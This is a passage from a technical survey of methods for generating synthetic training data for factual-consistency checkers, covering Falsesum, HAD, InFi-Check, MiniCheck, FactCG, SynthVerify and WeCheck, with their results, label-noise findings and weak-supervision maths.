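Falsesum is a generator that Utama and colleagues trained to write false summary sentences without ever showing it one. It needs a document and a human-written summary sentence, which it processes as follows:

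1. A parser extracts short phrases from both texts. Some describe what happened (predicates) and others who or what was involved (arguments). The program shuffles them into two lists.
2. The program blanks out randomly chosen predicates and arguments in the summary sentence.
3. It adds a control code, either "intrinsic" or "extrinsic", with equal probability.
4. T5, a language model, fills in the blanks.

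During training, the right answer is always the original sentence. When the code is "intrinsic", the lists include the missing phrases, so T5 learns to fill the blanks from the lists. When the code is "extrinsic", the program removes those phrases from the lists, so T5 learns to come up with its own.

To generate false sentences, the program removes the correct phrases from the lists with either code. With "intrinsic", T5 still picks from the lists, which now contain only wrong phrases. "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges" became "Many of the children face federal fraud charges." With "extrinsic", T5 writes a new phrase. An alliance that was pressing for action at a climate conference became one that "is planning to impose limits on emissions". The sentences are labelled "inconsistent" on the assumption that T5 won't produce the correct phrase anyway.

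Utama and colleagues split the CNN/DailyMail summaries into single sentences, trained T5 on 394,774 of them and ran the trained model on another 262,692. For each of these, the human sentence serves as a consistent claim and T5's version as an inconsistent one. They added a random 100,000 of the resulting examples to MNLI and trained a checker on the mixture, starting from the language model RoBERTa. Unlike Kryściński and colleagues, they kept MNLI's neutral examples and treated them as inconsistent.

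They tested the checker on four collections of real summaries with human labels. For comparison, they trained other checkers with 100,000 examples from FactCC or from DocNLI, a dataset made partly by having a language model replace words and sentences in news summaries. Ranksum scores are the percentage of documents for which the checker ranked a consistent summary first, and the other scores are balanced accuracy. Two of the published averages don't match their rows, so the last column is a plain mean of the four scores.

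| Training data | FactCC test data | Ranksum | QAGS | SummEval | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI, whole articles | 57.9 | 51.4 | 52.7 | 48.8 | 52.7 |
| MNLI, sentence by sentence | 72.1 | 68.0 | 71.1 | 55.3 | 66.6 |
| MNLI + DocNLI | 58.1 | 53.6 | 57.1 | 52.6 | 55.4 |
| MNLI + FactCC | 73.9 | 67.3 | 73.5 | 60.0 | 68.7 |
| MNLI + Falsesum | 83.5 | 72.9 | 75.1 | 65.2 | 74.2 |

Training on Falsesum's examples gave the best results on all four test sets, and on FactCC's own test set it beat training on FactCC's examples by almost ten points. The second row is a baseline that uses no synthetic examples, only MNLI and the sentence-by-sentence scoring of Falke and colleagues. FactCC's examples improved on this baseline by two points and Falsesum's by almost eight.

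Falsesum's more plausible errors may not explain this lead, because its consistent claims also differ from FactCC's. FactCC's are copied or back-translated article sentences, while Falsesum's are human summaries, which reword and combine sentences as real summarizers do. A fair test would pair the same consistent claims with each kind of error. Utama and colleagues instead removed parts of the Falsesum data, keeping the total at 100,000 examples. The mean score fell by 5.0 points without the intrinsic errors, by 2.2 without the extrinsic ones and by 1.1 when they kept only one claim from each pair. The intrinsic errors probably mattered most because these benchmarks consist mainly of CNN/DailyMail summaries, where such errors are more common.

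The false sentences are harder to spot than FactCC's, but the classifier still labelled about 69% of sentences correctly without seeing the documents, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the false sentences are plainly absurd, such as "Luis Suarez took three minutes to ignite symbolism."

Falsesum's labels are also noisy. Utama and colleagues read 200 of the generated sentences and found that only 86% of those with the intrinsic code and 81% of those with the extrinsic code were inconsistent with the article. For example, a sentence about cocktail sales growing by over a tenth in two years became "Cocktails have soared in popularity over the past two years", which the article supports. T5 tended to copy from the lists when it should have invented something, so only 65% of the sentences with the extrinsic code had the intended type of error.

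FactCC's rules need only articles, but Falsesum needs a human-written summary for each one, both to train the generator and to supply the sentences it falsifies. News sites publish such summaries, but for contracts or medical records somebody might have to write them. The summaries also have to be consistent with their articles, which rules out collections like XSum, where most are not.

### HAD: inserting errors by prompt

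Developers can now describe the error they want to a general-purpose model instead of training a special generator. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this for 11 categories of hallucination. Many of these fall outside factual consistency, including four that concern facts about the world and others that cover ignored instructions or answers that contradict themselves. The two most relevant are contradictions of the input and "baseless information", which roughly match intrinsic and extrinsic errors.

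They began with correct outputs from existing datasets for summarization, dialogue, mathematics and other tasks, and decided by hand which categories of error could occur in each task. They then gave GPT-4o a correct output, a definition of one category and three examples, and told it to insert a single error of that kind and change nothing else. GPT-4o returned the altered output and the words it had changed. The original output serves as the correction, so the trained models learn to detect, mark and repair an error in one go.

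Xu and colleagues filtered the outputs by having GPT-4o judge each one against a list of criteria. An output meant to contain baseless information must add something that the input lacks without contradicting the input. This criterion keeps extrinsic errors, which CECOR's filter would discard because it keeps only contradictions. About 82% of the outputs passed. The final training set has 90,172 examples, with one correct output for every two hallucinated ones.

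The filter seems to have been lenient. When Xu and colleagues checked 1,240 of the constructed examples by hand to build a test set, only 66% met the criteria. The other 34% were not all mislabelled, since an example could also fail because it had a second error or belonged in another category. Filtering made little difference to the trained model, whose average F1 across the categories was 76.3 with filtering and 75.7 without.

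On the resulting test set, their 14-billion-parameter model distinguished hallucinated from correct outputs with 89.1% accuracy, compared with 63.1% for GPT-4o. But the errors in that set were generated with the same prompts as those in the training data, so results on other data are more informative. The table compares GPT-4o with HAD-14B-Binary, a version of the model that marks and corrects errors but doesn't name their category. HaluEval is a large benchmark of hallucinations, and FaithBench consists of summaries by recent language models. The scores are accuracy, except for FaithBench, where they are balanced accuracy.

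| Test data | Source of the errors | GPT-4o | HAD-14B-Binary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HaluEval, dialogue | Generated on purpose | 73.6 | 82.2 |
| HaluEval, question answering | Generated on purpose | 86.3 | 92.4 |
| HaluEval, summarization | Generated on purpose | 71.4 | 84.6 |
| HaluEval, general requests | Ordinary model responses | 81.3 | 76.6 |
| FaithBench | Ordinary model summaries | 56.3 | 57.7 |

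HAD clearly outperforms the other model when a language model produced the errors on purpose, as in HAD's training data. On natural hallucinations, it does worse in one comparison and about the same in another, with both models barely above chance. Xu and colleagues list the reliance on synthetic errors as a limitation, because these don't capture the full variety of natural ones.

### InFi-Check: writing both kinds of claim

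Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, need neither human summaries nor ready-made correct answers. They start from news and Wikipedia articles of 300 to 1,000 words and proceed in four steps:

1. GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 writes a summary of roughly 100 to 200 words.
2. A different model finds the article sentences that support each summary sentence.
3. Three models vote on whether this evidence is sufficient. If it isn't, a model rewrites the summary sentence and the vote is repeated until the sentence passes.
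4. GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet falsifies the summary in nine different ways, explaining each change.

The consistent labels therefore depend on the vote, and the inconsistent ones depend mostly on the model having followed its instructions. The training set has 15,660 examples from 1,263 articles, and 22% of the examples contain no errors.

Some of the nine strategies resemble FactCC's swaps of names and pronouns, but others make changes that no simple rule could. One turns a prediction into a fact, so that a film industry that "should still reach" $9 billion in 2023 has "reached" it. Another merges two sentences and gives one subject's action to another. In the published example, a district attorney had not returned requests for comment, but in the merged sentence the newspaper reporting the charges had not returned them. A third strategy reverses the order of two events. A fourth drops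 part of a phrase, and its results can be debatable. For example, it changes "In France and Italy, he wrote his last work" to "In France, he wrote his last work", which is incomplete but arguably not false.

Human experts checked 100 training examples and found no problem in 78. Three had a correct claim labelled "inconsistent", a much lower rate than Falsesum's. In another 11, a sentence that had passed the vote was unsupported. That matters little if the claim already contains a deliberate error, but it makes the label wrong if the claim is supposed to be error-free.

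Bai and colleagues trained two eight-billion-parameter models to check a claim sentence by sentence, giving the evidence, the type of error, an explanation and a correction. They tested these on FRANK, a set of human-labelled summaries from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and on six other benchmarks that cover search answers, expert questions and meeting summaries. They also trained a version of one model, Qwen3-8B, on the same examples with only the labels "hallucinated" and "no error". The scores are balanced accuracy on the CNN/DailyMail and XSum parts of FRANK, and the average F1 of the two classes on the other six benchmarks.

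| Qwen3-8B | InFi-Check's own test | FRANK | Mean of six others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted, without training | 51.2 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| Trained with two labels | 82.7 | 72.0 | 69.9 |
| Trained with types and explanations | 93.5 | 80.8 | 83.7 |

Training with two labels greatly improved results on InFi-Check's own errors, didn't improve them on FRANK, and made them worse on average elsewhere. The same false claims helped on real summaries only when the checker also learned what was wrong with each one. Like the positions that FactCC's program records, this information takes little extra work to collect, because the model that inserts an error can describe it at the same time.

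Bai and colleagues credit the error types and the structured explanations jointly. The HAD results suggest that the explanations matter more, since HAD-14B-Binary scored higher on FaithBench than the version that also names the error category (57.7 against 51.9). InFi-Check also transfers worst at naming the error type. The trained Qwen model named it correctly in 92% of cases on its own test but only 39% on FRANK, although the FRANK figure is somewhat too low because many of those summaries contain several errors.

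On FRANK, the fully trained Qwen model scored about ten points higher than MiniCheck, a checker whose training data comes partly from altering the document instead of the claim. On the six other benchmarks, the Qwen model scored 83.7, compared with 81.4 for MiniCheck and 85.9 for GPT-5.

### The same sentence, falsified by rule and by a model

The invented article about the Mill Street bridge contains the sentence "Mayor Ana Alvarez said on Tuesday that she would spend $3 million on repairs." The first two false claims below follow FactCC's rules. The other three show what a prompted model might write if told to contradict the article, add unsupported information, or turn a prediction into a fact.

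| Method | False claim | What a checker could exploit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entity swap | Mayor Tom Reed said on Tuesday that she would spend $3 million on repairs. | "Tom" doesn't fit "she" |
| Number swap | Mayor Ana Alvarez said on Tuesday that she would spend $20 million on repairs. | One item differs from an article sentence that otherwise matches |
| Model: contradiction | Mayor Ana Alvarez said on Tuesday that she would spend $3 million on a new bridge instead of repairs. | "Instead of", if it is rare in consistent claims |
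| Model: addition | Mayor Ana Alvarez said on Tuesday that she would spend $3 million in state funding on repairs. | Extra length, and words that the article lacks |
| Model: prediction to fact | Mayor Ana Alvarez spent $3 million on repairs. | No "said" or "would", if consistent claims usually keep them |

A checker can spot an entity swap from a single sentence because it sounds wrong. Claims written by a language model read naturally, so the clues appear only across thousands of examples, because the model repeats the same kinds of change, and only in claims labelled inconsistent. In Falsesum, for instance, T5 processed every false sentence and none of the true ones. InFi-Check reduces this difference by having language models write the consistent claims too, but the false ones still go through an extra round of editing.

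To test whether their checkers depended on such habits, Bai and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2, which had written none of the original errors, falsify claims for a new test set. The Qwen model's accuracy across the error types fell from 92% to 82%. GPT-4o's accuracy also fell, from 65% to 44%, so the new errors may be harder to classify, and the Qwen model's drop need not mean that it had learned to recognize GPT-4o's and Claude's style.

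In *Fact over Fiction*, Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) tested for shortcuts more directly, using English translations of Sinhala sentences. They made false translations by swapping names, numbers and other words by rule, and by having a translation model rewrite the English with a lot of randomness. A detector trained without the Sinhala originals scored a false translation higher than a correct one 85% of the time, so it could often detect the errors from the English alone. A detector trained with the originals did so 97% of the time.

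The detector that was given both texts nevertheless relied on the source sentence. It flagged 4.5% of the correct translations when they were paired with their own source sentence, and all of them when Obeysekara and Jayatilleke paired them with a different one. The detector also learned to treat harmless synonyms, such as "stated" for "said", as errors, because the program that labelled its training data compared spellings and marked reworded passages as wrong.

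## Altering the document instead of the claim

The methods described so far change the claim but not the document, so a checker can learn to recognize tampered claims. Some groups instead remove the claim's evidence from the document. The invented article about the Mill Street bridge supports the claim "Alvarez promised $3 million for repairs". Without the article's second sentence, the same claim has no support. If the training set pairs the claim with both versions of the article, a model that ignores the article can do no better than chance on those pairs.

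Removing a claim's evidence also turns it into an extrinsic error, the type that FactCC's training set mostly lacked.

### From a claim to a document

Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, wanted a small model that could check language models' answers. They thought existing small checkers overlooked individual facts in longer claims and struggled to combine information from several sentences. One of their examples is a summary in which airlines consider both weather and labor problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The expert in the source interview disagrees about labor but accepts bad weather as an excuse. Part of the summary is therefore unsupported, and a checker can only detect this by comparing two speakers' remarks.

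Most collections of real errors existed only as test sets, so they generated their own training data. They made half of it with a method called claim-to-document, which starts from about 400 human-written claims from Wikipedia:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts, the smallest statements that a checker can verify separately.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
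3. GPT-4 writes a one-paragraph news article that mentions all these sentences without stating what follows from them.
4. The program drops one of the sentences, and GPT-4 writes a new article from the rest. They repeat this for every sentence.
5. GPT-3.5 combines the facts into every possible subclaim, and the program pairs the subclaims with the articles.

One published example starts from the claim that more than 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which has a capacity of 3,000. The claim contains two facts. The reader has to work out the capacity from the full article, which says that a renovation doubled the old capacity of 1,500. Supporting the other fact, the number of people staying there, requires both the size of the caravan and the location of its camp. The two facts yield three subclaims (each fact alone, and both together) and four reduced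 articles. The published example includes all the articles below except the third.

| Article | Over 5,000 at the stadium | Capacity of 3,000 | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Without the caravan's size | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| Without the camp's location | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| Without the old capacity | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
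| Without the doubling | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

A claim with two facts gives 7 supported and 8 unsupported examples. In general, a claim with k facts gives (k + 1) × 2^k − 2k − 1 supported examples and k × 2^k unsupported ones, so a claim with three facts gives 49 examples in total.

These counts assume that removing a sentence always leaves the claim unsupported. To test this, the program uses GPT-4 to check whether the affected fact still follows from the other sentence of its pair and the claim's remaining facts, and discards the reduced article if it does. Tang and colleagues used this short list instead of the whole article because GPT-4 is more accurate on short texts. The check eliminated 53% of the reduced articles, even though the removed sentences were meant to be indispensable. At that rate, a claim with two facts yields on average 4.9 supported and 3.8 unsupported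 examples, or 44% unsupported, which is close to the 42% in the finished data.

Even when the wording stays the same, a model can use a claim's length to guess its label. In the table, the combined claim is unsupported in four of five cases, but each single fact is unsupported in only two of five. A model that never saw the articles would be right in 10 of 15 cases (67%) if it called every combined claim unsupported and every single fact supported. The classifier that Utama and colleagues trained without documents did about as well on Falsesum's data (69%). But length is a less harmful clue than an odd phrase, because longer claims in real text also have more places for an error.

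### From a document to a claim

An article that GPT-4 writes from a list of sentences may not look much like a real one. Tang and colleagues therefore made the other half of their data from about 300 real news articles of roughly 500 words each. They call this method document-to-claim:

1. The program splits an article into three chunks, and GPT-4 summarizes each in one sentence of at most 15 words.
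2. GPT-3.5 splits each summary sentence into atomic facts and combines these into subclaims, as before.
3. The program deletes one sentence of the chunk at a time, and GPT-4 decides for each fact whether the shortened chunk still supports it.
4. The program pairs each summary sentence with the article's other two chunks, and GPT-4 checks every fact again.

A subclaim counts as supported only if GPT-4 accepted all its facts. If a deletion removes only irrelevant material, the label stays "supported", so the checker can't simply treat a gap in the text as a sign of missing evidence. It can't rely on document length either, because the median is 162 words for supported claims and 161 for unsupported ones.

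Here the labels depend directly on GPT-4's judgement, and one of the published examples is doubtful. Its claim is that production delays and postponements dashed hopes for the 2024 box office, potentially costing $500 million. GPT-4 wrote the claim from the middle chunk of an article on the Hollywood strikes, but it is also labelled as supported by the first chunk. That chunk estimates the loss at $400 million to $600 million, but its only content related to hopes for 2024 is a list of some delayed films.

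To check the labels, three of the researchers labelled 40 examples from each method and settled their disagreements by discussion. The automatic labels matched theirs in 80% of the claim-to-document examples and 78% of the document-to-claim ones, with a margin of error of about 12 points. Before the discussion, the individual researchers matched the final labels in only 85% and 88% of cases, respectively. This means many of the disputed examples were ambiguous. One claim was that a woman had married in a certain town, but the article mentioned only that the couple lived there after the wedding.

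### Results in 2024

Each method contributed 7,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from ANLI, an NLI dataset, choosing ones that earlier models had got wrong. They counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" labels as unsupported. Their best checker starts from Flan-T5, a language model with 770 million parameters, and trains on the document-to-claim examples last because their text is realistic. It splits long documents into chunks of about 500 words and uses the highest score from any chunk. It therefore can't combine evidence from distant parts of a document, even though Tang and colleagues designed the training data to teach it to combine sentences.

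The test benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, combines ten existing datasets and has about 13,000 human-labelled test examples. It covers news summaries, summaries of interviews and council meetings, answers from search engines and chatbots, and claims from Wikipedia. It leaves out two well-known benchmarks, HaluEval and SummEdits, because language models had been told to insert the errors, which made them unnatural. The overall score is the unweighted average of the balanced accuracies on each dataset. Except for MiniCheck, the checkers below are older models or general-purpose ones of the time.

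| Checker | Training examples for the task | Balanced accuracy | Cost of the test run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | None | 75.3 | $107 |
| MiniCheck, from Flan-T5 | 35,000 | 74.7 | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | None | 74.1 | $165 |
| MiniCheck, from AlignScore | 14,000 added to AlignScore's | 72.7 | $0.20 |
| AlignScore | 4.7 million | 70.4 | $0.20 |
| Goyal and Durrett's arc-level checker | 95,000 | 64.9 | $0.26 |
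| Flan-T5 trained on ANLI | 163,000 | 61.4 | $0.24 |

MiniCheck almost matched GPT-4 at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. The difference matters because checking takes many calls. Tang and colleagues cite biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 atomic facts. Checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 calls, which would cost $1.07 to $1.69 per biography at GPT-4's average price on the benchmark. But GPT-4 could have been run for less. When Tang and colleagues had it check all the sentences of a summary in one call, its accuracy hardly changed and the cost on two of the datasets fell from $16.70 to $6.72. This only works when all the sentences share a source document. MiniCheck's $0.24 also leaves out the cost of generating its training data.

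MiniCheck can also check a whole sentence at once. Splitting each claim into atomic facts and checking them one by one lowered its score by 1.4 points, raised GPT-4's by only 0.3, and multiplied the cost by two to four.

### How much the synthetic examples helped

Removing parts of the training data had a large effect in Tang and colleagues' ablation tests. Flan-T5 trained only on the 21,000 ANLI examples scored 59.9. Adding the claim-to-document examples raised the score to 71.5, adding the document-to-claim examples instead raised it to 72.7, and adding both raised it to 74.7.

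Much of that gain depends on the cutoff, which was fixed at 0.5 for these scores. With a cutoff tuned on each dataset's development set, the model trained on ANLI alone scored 69.1 and the full one 75.1, so the synthetic data added only 6.0 points, compared with 14.8 at the fixed cutoff. The larger figure is the relevant one for a developer without labelled examples, who can't tune a cutoff. The smaller figure better reflects how much the data improved the model's ability to tell supported from unsupported claims.

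The version of MiniCheck built on AlignScore gives the cleanest comparison, because it is the same model trained on 14,000 more examples. It gained 2.3 points with the fixed cutoff and 1.5 with tuned cutoffs, though the added examples amounted to less than 0.3% of AlignScore's original training data.

Tang and colleagues also tried simpler ways of generating data. In one, GPT-4 wrote a supporting article for a claim in a single step and then edited it so that it no longer fully supported the claim. In another, GPT-4 inserted errors into the summary sentences of the document-to-claim data, changing the claims but not the documents. Checkers trained on either kind of data did poorly on held-out examples from the full methods, and the one trained on altered summaries did worse than chance on claim-to-document examples.

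This comparison is the closest MiniCheck comes to directly testing altered documents against altered claims, but it favours the paper's own methods because the held-out examples were made with the same procedures as the MiniCheck data. Training on altered claims did not teach the checker to notice missing evidence. MiniCheck reports no LLM-AggreFact scores for the simpler data, so it is unclear whether altered claims would also have taught the checker less about real errors.

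A later version suggests that the recipe also works with a larger model and a different generator. Bespoke Labs' *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B* has seven billion parameters and was trained on the same mixture of 21,000 ANLI examples and 14,000 synthetic ones, but Llama 3.1 405B wrote the synthetic examples. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* page reports a score of 77.4 on LLM-AggreFact. The company credits much of the improvement to its selection of high-quality data. However, it keeps the selection method secret, and the model is about nine times the size of the original, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from data selection and how much from size.

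### What LLM-AggreFact measures

MiniCheck's training data is meant to teach a checker to combine sentences, and Tang and colleagues believe that most LLM-AggreFact examples require this. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*. They had GPT-4o-mini reason through 30,400 examples from nine of the benchmark's datasets and sorted the explanations by type. Most consisted of finding a passage that directly matches or contradicts the claim. Combining several pieces of information was much rarer overall, although about half of the CNN/DailyMail summaries needed it.

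They probably underestimate the difficulty, because they dropped the 21% of examples on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the human label, which likely include the hardest ones. Even so, their results make it doubtful that MiniCheck's lead comes mainly from reasoning across sentences. The data could also have helped by providing document-length examples, or just by moving the model's scores to the correct side of the cutoff.

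The labels add further uncertainty. Seo, Han and colleagues drew 1,749 examples for *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) from 14 benchmarks, including 11 in the current version of LLM-AggreFact. They had already excluded about 42% of the candidates because a language model judged the claim ambiguous or impossible to verify by itself, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." Of the 1,749 examples, they found 6.7% mislabelled and another 9.1% ambiguous. After they corrected or removed these, the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck dropped from second to fifth place among nine models.

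This correction may favour large general-purpose models. Seo and colleagues looked for wrong labels only where at least one of four such models disagreed with the human annotators, so any mistakes that the models shared with the annotators stayed in the data. They left those four models out of the ranking, but the other large models in it may well give similar answers. It is safest to treat a difference of one or two points on LLM-AggreFact as weak evidence of which checker is better.

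LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* explains that the benchmark now also includes an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth. Newer averages therefore aren't strictly comparable with those in the table above. RAGTruth has 16,371 test examples, more than the other ten datasets combined, but it counts for only one eleventh of the average.

### FactCG: claims that link several facts

In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) object to the amount of computation MiniCheck's sentence deletion requires on long documents. If an article has 24 sentences and each of the three summary sentences contains two facts, GPT-4 has to make 48 checks for the deletions and 12 more for the other chunks. Doubling the article's length would roughly double both the number of deletion checks and the length of the text in each, so GPT-4 would have to read about four times as much text. They also object that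 GPT-4 supplies the labels, which could limit the trained checker to GPT-4's own ability.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Health Fact-Checking with LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, also summarize documents and split the summaries into atomic facts, but then have a language model identify which document sentences entail which facts. A program could use those results to work out which facts lose support when a sentence is deleted, without querying the model again. If the results only covered sentences individually, they would miss facts that need two sentences together.

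Lei and colleagues also argue that MiniCheck's claims are too simple. They represent a document as a graph in which each link connects two people, places or things and has a short description of their relationship. A claim's number of "hops" is the number of connected links it draws on. In MiniCheck's document-to-claim data, 71% of the supported claims had only one hop. In RAGTruth, where the claims come from real language model outputs, the share was 43% to 51%, depending on the task. The gap is unsurprising, since MiniCheck uses summary sentences of at most 15 words and then splits them into smaller subclaims. Lei and colleagues didn't analyse the claim-to-document half of MiniCheck's data, which has longer claims.

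Their own method controls the number of hops:

1. GPT-4o extracts the graph from a document.
2. A program picks a chain of three or four links.
3. GPT-4o writes a sentence that mentions everything in the chain, which becomes the supported claim.
4. GPT-4o rewrites the document with one of the links removed, which makes the claim unsupported.

In the bridge article, a chain could lead from Tom Reed to the bridge he inspected, then to Ana Alvarez, who wants to repair it, and then to the $3 million. The claim might be "Ana Alvarez would spend $3 million on repairing the bridge in which Tom Reed found cracks." If the rewritten article no longer mentions who found the cracks, it no longer supports that part of the claim, but the rest of the claim still matches the article.

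GPT-4o is called once per document and twice for each pair of examples, so the number of calls no longer depends on the number of sentences. It also never has to judge whether a document supports a claim. But the labels still depend on GPT-4o following its instructions, and no check catches when it doesn't. In MiniCheck's claim-to-document method, more than half of the reduced articles still supported the claim. GPT-4o may do better when told exactly which link to remove, but documents often repeat important information, and the label is wrong if even one mention remains.

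Lei and colleagues produced 2,068 examples in this way from MiniCheck's own news documents. They made another 14,646 from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two collections of questions that require several facts to answer. For these, they turned each question and its answer into a statement. They then trained MiniCheck's three base models on its data plus their own. The scores are balanced accuracy averaged over the 11 datasets.

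| Base model | MiniCheck, tuned cutoffs | FactCG, tuned cutoffs | MiniCheck, fixed cutoff | FactCG, fixed cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa | 74.4 | 75.4 | 73.5 | 73.4 |
| DeBERTa | 74.1 | 77.2 | 73.1 | 75.6 |
| Flan-T5 | 75.5 | 76.7 | 75.0 | 75.0 |

FactCG wins on all three base models when the cutoffs are tuned, but only on DeBERTa when the cutoff is fixed. The best FactCG model also needs a tuned cutoff to beat GPT-4o, which scored 75.9, and is slightly behind without one. Lei and colleagues argue that commercial products now let users adjust the cutoff, but choosing a good one requires labelled examples from the task.

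The comparison doesn't test their objections to sentence deletion either, because FactCG still trains on every example that MiniCheck made that way. It does show that adding claims with more hops can help. For the DeBERTa model, removing all the new examples lowered the score by 3.1 points, while removing only the question-based ones lowered it by 0.1 and only the document-based ones by 0.5. Either source alone therefore gave most of the gain, even the one with barely 2,000 examples.

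Lei and colleagues also tested whether the checkers detect missing evidence. They took Wikipedia claims for which annotators had marked the supporting sentences, kept those that needed more than one, and deleted part of the evidence from each document. A checker passed if it accepted the claim with the full document and rejected it with the reduced one. AlignScore passed in 14% of cases, MiniCheck's DeBERTa version in 27% and FactCG's in 34%. Training on altered documents thus improved the skill it was meant to teach, but FactCG's DeBERTa version still accepted 55% of the claims it had accepted before the deletion.

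Other evidence also favours harder claims. Seo and colleagues found that the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck scored well below the best general model on two benchmarks that require several steps of reasoning. Training on synthetic examples of such reasoning improved results on those benchmarks without worsening them elsewhere.

### SynthVerify: inventing the evidence

Unlike MiniCheck and FactCG, *SYNTHVERIFY* (Zhao and Flanigan, 2025) needs no claims or documents to start from. GPT-4o-mini first lists subject areas, such as climate science or political news, and describes what makes claims in each hard to verify. A program removes near-duplicates. For each area, the model drafts a plan for a piece of evidence and expands it into a paragraph. It then picks out three aspects of the paragraph, such as a statistic or the reliability of a source, and writes a supported claim about each.

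The evidence is synthetic, but the unsupported claims are altered versions of supported ones, so their wording again gives clues to the label. To write a claim that the evidence refutes, GPT-4o-mini replaces a name, changes a date or an attribute, or reverses a relationship. To write a claim for which the evidence is insufficient, it makes the supported claim vaguer. The prompt's example changes "a 70% reduction in hospitalization rates" to "a significant reduction". Most readers would say that evidence of a 70% reduction supports the vaguer claim. A checker trained on such examples could also learn to pick "not enough information" whenever a claim sounds vague. Three researchers labelled 50 of the generated examples, and the automatic label matched the majority's about 80% of the time, much as in MiniCheck's data.

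Zhao and Flanigan trained several models on this data and tested them on eight fact-checking benchmarks, most of which have three labels. Llama 3 8B's balanced accuracy rose from 39.8 to 59.9, and InternLM2.5 7B's from 49.6 to 62.8. The benchmarks' claims come from sources such as Wikipedia, web forums and scientific papers, so the results don't show how well the models would check summaries or chatbot answers.

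Much of Llama 3's 20-point gain may come simply from learning to use all the labels. Before training, the model scored exactly 33.3 on four of the benchmarks with three labels and 50.0 on one with two, which are the scores a model gets by always giving the same answer. Gemma 2 2B, a quarter of the size, scored 55.9 with no training on the task.

InternLM2.5 started from a better position, and one of its largest gains was on VitaminC, where its score rose from 33.3 to 58.7. VitaminC, a 2021 dataset, pairs each claim with two nearly identical passages, only one of which supports it. A model can't do well on such pairs without using the details of the evidence, so the training evidently taught more than a preference for certain wordings.

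Generating the data in steps mattered more than any single step. On three of the benchmarks, InternLM2.5 averaged 59.2 after training on 20,000 examples from the full procedure. Leaving out the evidence plan reduced this to 55.2, and leaving out either of two other steps lowered it by less than two points. Training on evidence and claims that GPT-4o-mini wrote together from a single prompt gave an average of 42.8, below the model's 46.7 without any training. Even 30,000 single-prompt examples gave only 48.7, while 5,000 from the full procedure gave 58.1.

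## Letting a model label real outputs

SynthVerify's data contains nothing that a summarizer or chatbot wrote in ordinary use. Other groups think the errors should be real and only the labels synthetic. They run text generators on unannotated documents and have other models judge whatever comes out. This avoids any mismatch between invented and natural errors, at least for the generators they run, and nobody has to decide in advance what an error looks like.

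Using real outputs shifts the difficulty to labelling them. The labelling model has to compare each output with its document, and if it could do this perfectly, it would already be the checker the researchers want to train.

### Three weak scorers and a vote

In *WeCheck*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) used three imperfect checkers as labellers. QAFactEval turns a claim into questions and compares the answers with those found in the document. SummaC runs an NLI model sentence by sentence. They trained the third, a DeBERTa model that reads the whole document, on four NLI datasets. Most of the claims were BART summaries of CNN/DailyMail and XSum articles, and the rest were replies from two dialogue systems and sentence pairs from a paraphrase dataset.

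The three scores aren't comparable, because the DeBERTa model is often extremely confident in both directions, while the other two are confident only when they give low scores. Wu and colleagues therefore use ranks. The claims that a scorer rates highest get its vote for "consistent", those it rates lowest get its vote for "inconsistent", and on the rest it abstains. (The published settings are the top 75% and the bottom 25%, which would leave no abstentions. They may have meant the 75th percentile, in which case each scorer abstains on half the claims.)

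A labelling model, built like Snorkel's, then combines the votes. It assumes that scorer i votes with probability β_i and that its vote is right with probability α_i, independently of the other scorers. If a claim is consistent, a vote for "consistent" has probability β_i × α_i, a vote for "inconsistent" has probability β_i × (1 − α_i), and an abstention has probability 1 − β_i. Let A be the product of these over all scorers, and B the same product if the claim is inconsistent. If both labels are equally likely beforehand, then

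P(consistent) = A / (A + B).

The β terms are the same in A and B, so they cancel. Suppose that the scorers are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time, and that the best one disagrees with the other two:

| Scorer | Accuracy α | Vote | Factor in A | Factor in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question answering | 0.9 | Inconsistent | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| NLI by sentence | 0.7 | Consistent | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| NLI on the whole document | 0.6 | Consistent | 0.6 | 0.4 |
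| Product | | | 0.042 | 0.108 |

The probability that the claim is consistent is 0.042/0.150 = 0.28. A majority vote would have labelled it consistent.

No correct labels are needed to estimate the accuracies, because the scorers' rates of agreement are enough. If a_ij is the share of claims on which scorers i and j agree, then independence implies that

2a_ij − 1 = (2α_i − 1)(2α_j − 1).

Three scorers give three such equations. In the example, the pairs would agree on 66%, 58% and 54% of claims. If every scorer beats chance, only accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 fit those rates.

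This method fails when scorers share mistakes. Suppose the two NLI scorers make some of the same errors and so agree on 70% of claims instead of 54%, and nothing else changes. The equations then give accuracies of 0.68, 0.95 and 0.72, so the best scorer appears to be the worst. The claim in the table would get a probability of 0.96 instead of 0.28. Two of WeCheck's three scorers are NLI models, so the independence assumption is doubtful there.

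Wu and colleagues take three precautions against wrong labels when they train the final checker. They start from the DeBERTa model already trained on NLI, discard claims whose probability is too uncertain, and train on the probability itself instead of rounding it to a label. With p as the labelling model's probability and f as the checker's, the loss for each claim is

−[p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)],

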